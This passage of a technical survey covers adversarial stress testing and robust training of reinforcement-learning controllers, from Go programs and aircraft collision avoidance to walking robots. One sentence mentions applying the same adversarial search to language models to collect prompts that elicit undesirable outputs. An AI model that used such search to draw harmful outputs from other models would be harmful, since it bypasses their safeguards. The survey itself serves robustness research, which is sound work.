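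With only four repeats, estimated regret can be high by chance. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time from some arrangement, and neither ever concedes. The true regret is zero, but there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference policy scores in all four repeats and TiZero in none, which gives an estimate of 1. Because the grid keeps the highest estimates, it collects lucky results like this one. Testers can filter them out by running the stored arrangements again. Luck is less likely to explain weaknesses that are visible in how TiZero plays, such as constant sprinting.

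The choice of reference policies also matters, because a weakness they all share produces no regret. Checkpoints from a single training run probably share many weaknesses. The simple bots helped because they consistently pass to better-placed teammates, which TiZero often fails to do.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies the same kind of search to language models to collect varied prompts that make a model produce undesirable outputs.

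### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Testers can also restrict the adversary so that it never makes the task hopeless. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a restriction. In its example, a robot in an open field can lose nearly all its sensor information for a moment and still recover, but the same attack on a narrow bridge would make crossing virtually impossible. The strength of the attack therefore has to depend on the state.

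Their rule compares three returns, each for the best policy under the given conditions: Q_none without an attack, Q_worst under the strongest allowed attack, and Q_attack under the attack in question. The adversary may use the attack only if

Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α [Q_none(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a)]

With α = 0 the adversary may use any attack within the original limits, and with α = 1 it may not reduce the best possible return at all. Suppose the best policy would collect 9 without an attack and 1 under the worst attack. If α is 0.6, any permitted attack must leave a return of at least 1 + 0.6 × (9 − 1) = 5.8 achievable. A controller that collects 3 under such an attack therefore falls at least 2.8 short of what a better controller could collect.

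In practice, an existing attack method chooses the direction of the disturbance, and a learned critic estimates the return at 40 strengths. The program finds the largest strength that satisfies the rule, then draws strengths at random, mostly below it. Because the best policy is unknown, a slightly older copy of the controller takes its place.

Using an older copy of the controller as the reference policy makes sense in training, for which Schott and colleagues designed the method, but it would be a problem in testing. If the older copy has the same fault as the controller, an attack that triggers the fault also lowers the copy's return, and the program may reject the attack as too strong. Testers would need an independent reference policy without that fault.

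Schott and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using false sensor readings. Against a fixed controller, lower values of α produced stronger attacks and lower returns, as intended. When they continued training the controller under attack, α = 0.6 gave the best results. This controller outperformed those trained with attacks of constant or random strength, whether or not it was under attack. They left attacks on the robot's physical movement for future work.

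### The most likely path to a failure

A failure can be both real and avoidable but depend on disturbances that almost never occur. Limits on the size of each disturbance do not rule this out, because a sequence of individually ordinary disturbances may still be extremely unlikely. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) addresses this by searching for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the aim as

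maximise Π_t p(d_t | s_t), provided that the episode ends in a failure

where p(d|s) is the probability of disturbance d in state s, or its probability density if disturbances are continuous. Testers estimate p from data or expert knowledge. The adversary's reward has three parts:

- R_E, a fixed reward, if the episode ends in a failure
- −m if it ends without one, where m measures how far the system was from failing
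- log p(d|s) at every other step.

Rewards are not discounted, so the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Suppose a drone crashes either after one gust with a probability of 1 in 100 million, or after five successive gusts with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The single gust earns −18.4 and the five gusts earn −11.5, so the adversary learns to produce the five gusts. R_E must be large enough that even an unlikely failure earns more than no failure. The distance m gives the adversary something to learn from before it has caused a failure.

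AST can also test software whose internal state is hidden. The adversary chooses the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and the simulator turns each seed into a disturbance drawn from p. The search returns to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same formulation for systems at sea.

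Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. AST found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the adversary then chose the pilots' movements, so these figures are not accident rates.

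Many of the two-aircraft failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude after the warning but before the pilots responded. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly flew toward the other aircraft. One three-aircraft failure exposed a problem in ACAS X itself. The system sends coordination messages between pairs of aircraft, so all three could receive conflicting messages and be told to follow the same climb rate.

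Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. The limit applies to each failure path separately, so if 100,000 paths each have a probability of one in a million, the total probability of failure is 10%. The limit also depends on an accurate model of everything in the scenario and on a search that does not stop at a local optimum, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

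### Failures in one system but not another

Differential AST looks for sequences in which the tested system fails and a baseline system does not. It runs two simulators from the same starting point with the same random seeds. The adversary's reward includes R_E if the tested system fails and −R_E if the baseline fails. If the tested system does not fail, its distance from failure lowers the reward, and if the baseline does not fail, its distance raises the reward. The log-probabilities of both sequences are added to the reward as before.

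This is close to maximising regret relative to a single reference policy, with an extra preference for likely disturbances. If the baseline avoids the collision, the collision was probably avoidable from that starting position. The comparison is imperfect because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two systems act differently.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each.

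| System that failed | System that did not | Failure paths | Separate encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

It is better to compare the number of separate encounters, since several paths from one encounter may show nearly the same failure. ACAS X does better by either measure, and it also did better in ordinary simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

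Some of the failures unique to ACAS X result from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X warns pilots later than TCAS does to help avoid unnecessary alerts. In one large set of simulated encounters, it issued 52% fewer alerts in total. But later warnings leave pilots less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. A differential test can reveal this drawback, but it can't determine whether the reduction in alerts justifies it.

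### Do rare failures matter?

One objection to this kind of testing is that finding worst cases does little to measure ordinary risk. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 of the failures specific to ACAS X to be rare in operation. Sudden manoeuvres toward another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. Designers could make ACAS X intervene sooner in such cases, but then it would issue more alerts in ordinary flights.

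A good result in a worst-case test can also mislead. Engineers often assume that a system that passes the most critical test will pass easier ones, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption generally fails for self-driving cars, because an autopilot does not always choose the most suitable action. *Dynasto* (2026), also on testing self-driving cars, calls for tests that find many varied failures that are plausible and relevant to safety.

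The usual argument for counting rare failures is that they can dominate the expected harm, which is each failure's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose a minor fault occurs once in 1,000 episodes and has a severity of 10, while a crash occurs once in 10 million episodes and has a severity of 10 million. The expected harm per episode is 0.01 for the minor fault and 1 for the crash, so the crash matters 100 times as much even though ordinary tests would probably never show it.

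The reply is correct, but it depends on the estimated probability. If the crash really occurs once in 10 billion episodes, its expected loss is 0.001 and the minor fault matters ten times as much. Testers can estimate such probabilities by importance sampling, but the estimates are only as accurate as their models of the disturbances. Those models are likely to be least accurate for combinations of disturbances that rarely appear in the data.

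A failure's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency when someone benefits from it. Flight data is useful for predicting how often pilots will make a dangerous turn because pilots do not try to collide. But some Go players, who wanted to win, began exploiting KataGo's weakness to rings after the adversary revealed it.

The downsides of a repair also matter. Earlier warnings would burden every flight that receives an unnecessary alert. The conflict between messages in three-aircraft encounters was also very rare, but the development teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were already working to fix it.

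## Does retraining the controller on the failures remove them?

A controller trained further against an adversary that exposed a fault usually learns to resist that adversary quickly. But the adversary was tuned to the old controller, and the retrained one may have different faults, or the same fault in a slightly different form. To find out, testers have to freeze the retrained controller and train a new adversary against it.

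### The fresh-adversary test

The rock-paper-scissors controller from earlier plays rock half the time and loses an average of 0.25 a round to an adversary that always plays paper. If developers retrain it against that adversary alone, it learns to play scissors every time. It then wins every round against the old adversary, but a new adversary will learn to play rock and win every round. The retraining raises the controller's exploitability from 0.25 to 1.

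In symbols, if π′ is the retrained controller and α is the old adversary, then

J(π′, α) ≥ min over α′ of J(π′, α′)

The left side can reach the maximum the game allows while the right side stays as low as before or falls further. A sound test therefore has four parts.

1. Run the old adversaries against the frozen, retrained controller, to check that the known attacks no longer work.
2. Train new adversaries against it under the same limits, with at least as much training as the original attack needed.
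3. Run the same procedure on the original controller and compare the results.
4. Measure the retrained controller's ordinary performance, which the retraining may have damaged.

Some of the new adversaries should be trained from scratch. An adversary initialized from an old one can quickly find a variant of the old attack, but it may never explore other kinds of attack.

Retraining did not remove the failures in an early test on simulated humanoids. Czempin and Gleave (2022) recount in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that Gleave and colleagues retrained one of their controllers against an adversary that had finished training. The controller learned to resist that adversary, but another adversary trained against the retrained controller still beat it, and the controller did worse against ordinary opponents. The four-legged robot that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned did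 better, even against an adversary trained on the fine-tuned version.

### KataGo's repairs

The most thorough test of retraining so far comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied the retraining that KataGo's developer began in December 2022, after an adversary had learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones. KataGo kept learning from games against itself, but the developer started 0.08% of those games from hand-written ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples.

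By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against it. One used a new version of the ring attack. The other found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 version.

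| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Second ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second ring adversary | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift adversary | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third ring adversary | 4,096 | 75% |

In May 2024, rerunning only the old adversaries would have suggested that both faults were repaired. But the third ring adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Its training started from an adversary that an earlier team had trained against KataGo's May 2023 version, and it took another 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor). That is less than 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo version it beat, or 9% including the training of the adversary's predecessors.

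The repair still had some effect. The original adversary had won 97% of games against an unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 version almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair left fewer working variants of the attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added new positions only occasionally. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more persistent retraining would exhaust the possible attacks. They ran nine rounds, each with two stages, starting from the original ring adversary and a KataGo version that had never trained on ring positions.

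1. Freeze the latest adversary and train the Go program further, with 18% of its games against that adversary and 82% against itself. The games against itself preserve its general skill. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. Freeze the program and train the adversary further against it, first with very little search and then with more. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen amount of search, or when it has used up its computing budget.

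| Round | Training the program (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Training the program took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took about 5,100, or 18 times as many. In every round, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. It also kept its defences against the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every previous round.

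Each adversary nevertheless found another way to capture a ring. In round 1 the adversary built a small, safe group inside the ring, and in round 2 a very large one. In rounds 4 to 6 it marked out territory first and let the program invade, which cut off the group that would end up inside. By round 9 it had settled on a small diamond of stones. The program apparently learned each variant separately, whereas a person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

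The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the programs they trained on, probably because they had become stuck at local optima. The adversary from round 9 beat all nine versions of the program, including those three. If the experiment had ended after round 6 or round 8, the defence would have looked much more effective than it was.

The round-9 adversary beat the round-9 program, which had never trained against it, in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary and its predecessors took 26% as much computing power as training the program and everything it had learned from.

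### New adversaries against the final program

The round-9 adversary started with experience from the eight adversaries before it. A stricter test uses an adversary that has never trained against the intermediate versions of the program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two such adversaries against the final version.

One adversary started from an early checkpoint of the original, which had learned to beat KataGo without search but had not yet discovered rings. Although this is close to starting from scratch, the adversary still learned an unusual ring attack. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while the program builds a long ring held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them. Such a pair is normally secure because if the opponent plays on one side of the gap, the owner can connect on the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of the pairs. The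 program connects the pair instead of capturing one of the adversary's vulnerable stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final program. The other new adversary, which opens each game by passing several times, started training from the finished ring adversary and won 91% at 512 visits.

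Neither new adversary did well when the program searched more, winning only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, but it is hard to judge how much, because the round-9 adversary won 59% at the same setting, which proves that effective attacks exist. More training might also have helped the new adversaries, since the original one made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

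The retraining also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The KataGo version that the experiment started from won 66% of its games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the failure. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to recognise a large ring as a single group. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but an adversary fine-tuned against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is training through self-play, although they cannot rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

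### Training against several adversaries at once

In the nine rounds, the program faced one new adversary at a time. Another approach is to train against several adversaries from the start. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the only adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, one of them can exploit that lean by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn a gait that copes with both winds.

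RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations) draws one adversary at random for each episode and trains both that adversary and the controller on the episode. The adversaries start from different random weights, and nothing else forces them to differ. Each can alter the robot's motor commands by up to a quarter of the controller's maximum command.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with several random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. A controller trained with a single adversary scored well against that adversary and very badly against those from other runs. Controllers trained with three adversaries did about as well against other runs' adversaries as against their own.

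Swapping takes little compute, since ten training runs provide 90 new pairings without further training. It is a weaker test than a fresh adversary because none of the swapped adversaries was trained against the controller it meets. The swap test can show that a controller has a problem, but it cannot rule out that the controller would lose to an adversary trained against it. Each of the three adversaries may also have been weaker because they shared the same total amount of experience.

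Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and point to a separate test, in which they changed the friction of different parts of the robot's body in eight ways. The table gives the average return.

| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
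| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Extra adversaries helped a lot on the Hopper, moderately on the Half-Cheetah and hardly at all on the Ant. On the Hopper, results stopped improving after three adversaries, possibly because each one received too little training. Randomly varying friction and mass during training worked slightly better than adding adversaries on the Hopper and the Ant. It failed on the Half-Cheetah, apparently because the controller specialized in very slippery conditions at the expense of the rest.

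### How much training does a new attacker need?

Czempin and Gleave avoided that dilution by giving every opponent as much training as the controller. They measured robustness by how long a new adversary must train before it outperforms the frozen controller. This measure is useful even if every controller eventually loses.

Training alternated between the opponents learning against the frozen controller and the controller learning against all the frozen opponents. In Laser Tag, a game in which two players score by hitting each other with a light beam, the populations ranged from 20 to 80 opponents. The baseline controller learned by self-play for 25 million steps, and an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform it.

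The attacker generally needed more steps against controllers trained with larger populations of opponents, though the results were noisy. It needed almost twice as many against a controller trained with 80 opponents as against the self-play controller. The defender's training grew by far more, because training 80 opponents and the controller takes 81 times as many steps as training the controller alone.

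With enough training, attackers outperformed the population-trained controllers on average. Against the self-play controllers, the attackers' average result peaked and then declined. This decline does not show that self-play is safer in the long run, because the attackers' training was unstable and a tester can keep the best adversary from the middle of a run.

In a second game, one player tries to reach a target while watching an opponent who knows where the target is. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful attack on the original version, but attacks began to work after they let the players send each other meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. In this version, training against two opponents made the controller much harder to exploit, and training against 16 was no better. They suggest that the number of opponents a developer needs depends on how many broad strategies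 the game allows, and this one has only a few.

A delay helps most when developers can limit an attacker's access, for example by restricting how often anyone can query the controller. It helps little once the weights are public, or if one person can publish an attack that others can copy.

### Adding a best response each round

In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, each side keeps a pool of every policy it has trained. In each round, each side trains a best response to a mixture of the policies in the other side's pool and adds that response to its own pool. The mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which each side may use only the policies it already has.

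Rock-paper-scissors shows why keeping the old policies helps. Suppose both sides start with rock alone.

1. The best response to rock is paper, so both sides add paper.
2. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best response is scissors, so both sides add scissors.
3. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against it, so the procedure stops.

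Retraining against only the latest opponent would have gone back to rock, as in the cycle described earlier.

In larger games, the procedure may have to add every possible strategy before it reaches an equilibrium. This is feasible with three strategies but infeasible in Go. The procedure also stops when the new best responses gain nothing, and a learned adversary may gain nothing because its training failed. In that case, the procedure estimates the controller's exploitability as zero even though a fault remains.

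*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adapts PSRO to robot control in a method called GRAD. Each round trains a new controller against a mixture of frozen adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of frozen controllers. GRAD then measures the return of every new pairing and recomputes the mixtures. It outputs a mixture of controllers rather than a single one.

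They also gave the adversary a more realistic limit. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, it must satisfy

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_t − p_{t+1}‖ ≤ ε̄

where ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε. A gust of wind can then build up but cannot reverse direction from one step to the next.

Liang and colleagues tested the finished controllers against adversaries trained from scratch. When the adversary falsified sensor readings within both limits, GRAD's average return on five simulated robots was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. When the adversary altered the motor commands of a simulated humanoid, GRAD's return was 40% higher than the strongest alternative's under both limits and 17% higher under only the limit on size. GRAD had trained against adversaries that obeyed both limits, so the 17% lead shows some resistance to a wider class of attacks.

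Liang and colleagues trained each type of controller ten times and reported the one with the median result under attack, so these figures are for a typical run, and some runs must have produced less robust controllers. Their proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium does not cover these robots, because it assumes a fixed number of possible actions and the robots' actions are continuous.

One of their results also shows that such attacks can miss a controller's worst failures. Against an earlier robust controller, WocaR-PPO, the adversary did more damage with a tight limit on how fast its disturbances could change than with a loose one. The loose limit allows every attack the tight one does, so the adversary under the loose limit had missed a stronger attack, much as local best response did in poker.

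### Forgetting in a simulated wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) raises the practical question of whether to keep old adversaries. Its controller runs two simulated turbines, one behind the other. The controller can raise the total power by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which steers the slow air behind that turbine past the rear one. The adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

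Quick and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the "arms race", each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. In "synthetic self-play", it trains against all earlier adversaries and random noise. In ordinary self-play, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time.

Both the controllers and the adversaries lost earlier abilities during retraining. One arms-race controller lost its ability to cope with random noise, and a later one could no longer run the turbines properly with accurate sensors. In both the arms race and synthetic self-play, the first adversaries were better than most later ones at fooling a conventional controller that chooses its angles from a model of the wind. Keeping old adversaries in the training mix helped the controller in ordinary conditions, where synthetic self-play did best in nearly every round. But even the synthetic self-play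 controller lost the ability to handle accurate sensors after round 8.

Quick and colleagues tested the best controller from each scheme against the strongest adversary from every scheme. The arms-race controller did best. In its worst pairing, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while a controller trained on random noise produced 39% less in its worst pairing.

This is weak evidence that an arms race is the best way to train. Quick and colleagues chose the winning controller, which came from round 7, for its average result against adversaries from the same study. The adversaries from the other two schemes had trained against other controllers, not the frozen winner. The researchers also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The study does show that the last controller in a series of repairs is not necessarily the best,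 and that each candidate needs testing against the old attacks and in normal conditions.

### Adversaries that hold back

Retraining can also fail because the adversary is too harsh. If it knocks a robot over in the first second of every episode, the robot learns little about walking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, propose a method called RACER that changes the adversary's reward from −r to

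−(r + R(s))

where R(s) is a measure of danger that rises when, for example, the robot's body gets too low. The adversary now pays for keeping the robot in dangerous states, so it eases off when the robot is already about to fall. On a simulated walker, this produced much higher returns than an adversary that pressed its advantage in those states.

RACER also changes how the critics learn. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overrating an action. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one is then often far too low. RACER adds a penalty proportional to the square of this difference, scaled to the estimates' typical size.

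After training, the RACER team froze each controller and continued to train an adversary against it. The table compares RACER with the best of four other adversarial methods on each task, giving the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Task | RACER | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper, standing | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah, running | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 |
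| Balancing a pole | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but no gap exceeds one standard deviation. Even its 42-point lead on the walker is only about 1.4 times the standard error, so five seeds are too few to establish it. The attack may also have been mild, since an ordinary controller that faced no adversary scored 261 on the walker and 498.5 on the pole, no better than RACER under attack. An adversary trained from scratch, with several settings per controller, would be a more demanding test.

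### Training safety separately

All these methods train one policy both to do its task and to survive attacks. *Turning Safety into Competence*, by Wu and colleagues, separates the two with S2C (Safety to Competence), a method developed for the quadruped touchdown game. An opponent in that game can win by provoking a fall, a collision or a step off the field. A policy that learns to avoid these and to score at the same time tends to become too cautious or too reckless, and a good opponent can exploit either.

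S2C has two training stages.

1. Train a safety filter. The MAGICS method described earlier produces a fallback policy and a critic for each robot, by training against an opponent whose only aim is to make the robot fail. The filter uses them to change an action that would lead to a failure.
2. Build the filter into the simulator and train the task policies. The robots play each other, and sometimes a saved policy from a growing pool. Each policy proposes actions, the filter corrects the dangerous ones, and the policy learns from what happens.

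The same filter stays in place when the robot is deployed. A filter added only at the end would interrupt a policy that had never learned to work with it.

The theory behind S2C starts from the set Ω* of states in which a robot can stay safe whatever its opponent does. An action is safe if it keeps the robot in Ω* whatever action the opponent takes. A perfect filter outputs only safe actions and never changes an action that is already safe.

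Wu and colleagues prove that if both robots have perfect filters, any Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game in which both robots must act safely, so neither robot is exploitable within that game. The proof is by contradiction. If a robot could do better by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same switch in the filtered game, because the filter would leave that policy's actions alone. The filtered game would then not have been at equilibrium.

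The theorem answers a common worry, that a safety filter must cost the robot some of its competitiveness. But it depends on several assumptions.

- The filters are perfect. A learned filter may block some safe actions, which gives an opponent without that restriction an advantage, or let some dangerous ones through.
- Training has reached an equilibrium, which self-play with a pool does not guarantee.
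- The game starts in a state from which both robots can stay safe, and there is always a rule for deciding who is at fault. In a collision, it is the robot that was closing in faster.
- The opponent also acts safely.

The assumption about the opponent matters most for adversarial testing. Suppose an opponent learns to lunge, scoring a touchdown 70% of the time and falling the other 30%. If a touchdown gains a point and a fall loses one, the lunge nets an average of 0.4 points a game. The theorem does not rule this out, because it does not consider policies that risk a fall. A perfect filter would still keep the S2C robot from falling, leaving the field or causing a collision.

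Wu and colleagues tested S2C on a simulated field of 5.2 by 3 metres, with two Unitree Go2 robots starting at opposite ends. They compared it with eight other methods for safe reinforcement learning, with 3,900 games for each pairing of methods. S2C had the highest win rate and Elo rating. It also had the highest win rates in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

The S2C robot then played against a person on a real field. As an attacker, it feinted past the person and scored, and as a defender, it followed quick changes of direction without losing its footing. Robots trained by other methods made the mistakes the filter is meant to prevent. One attacker ran off the field while turning, another collided with the person, and a defender fell during a chase.

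S2C also had the lowest measured exploitability in the symmetric game, but exploitability here was just the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the tournament, averaged over training seeds. Those opponents had learned to play the game in general, and none had trained against the frozen S2C robot, so the tournament is closer to the seed-swap test than to training a new adversary against that robot.
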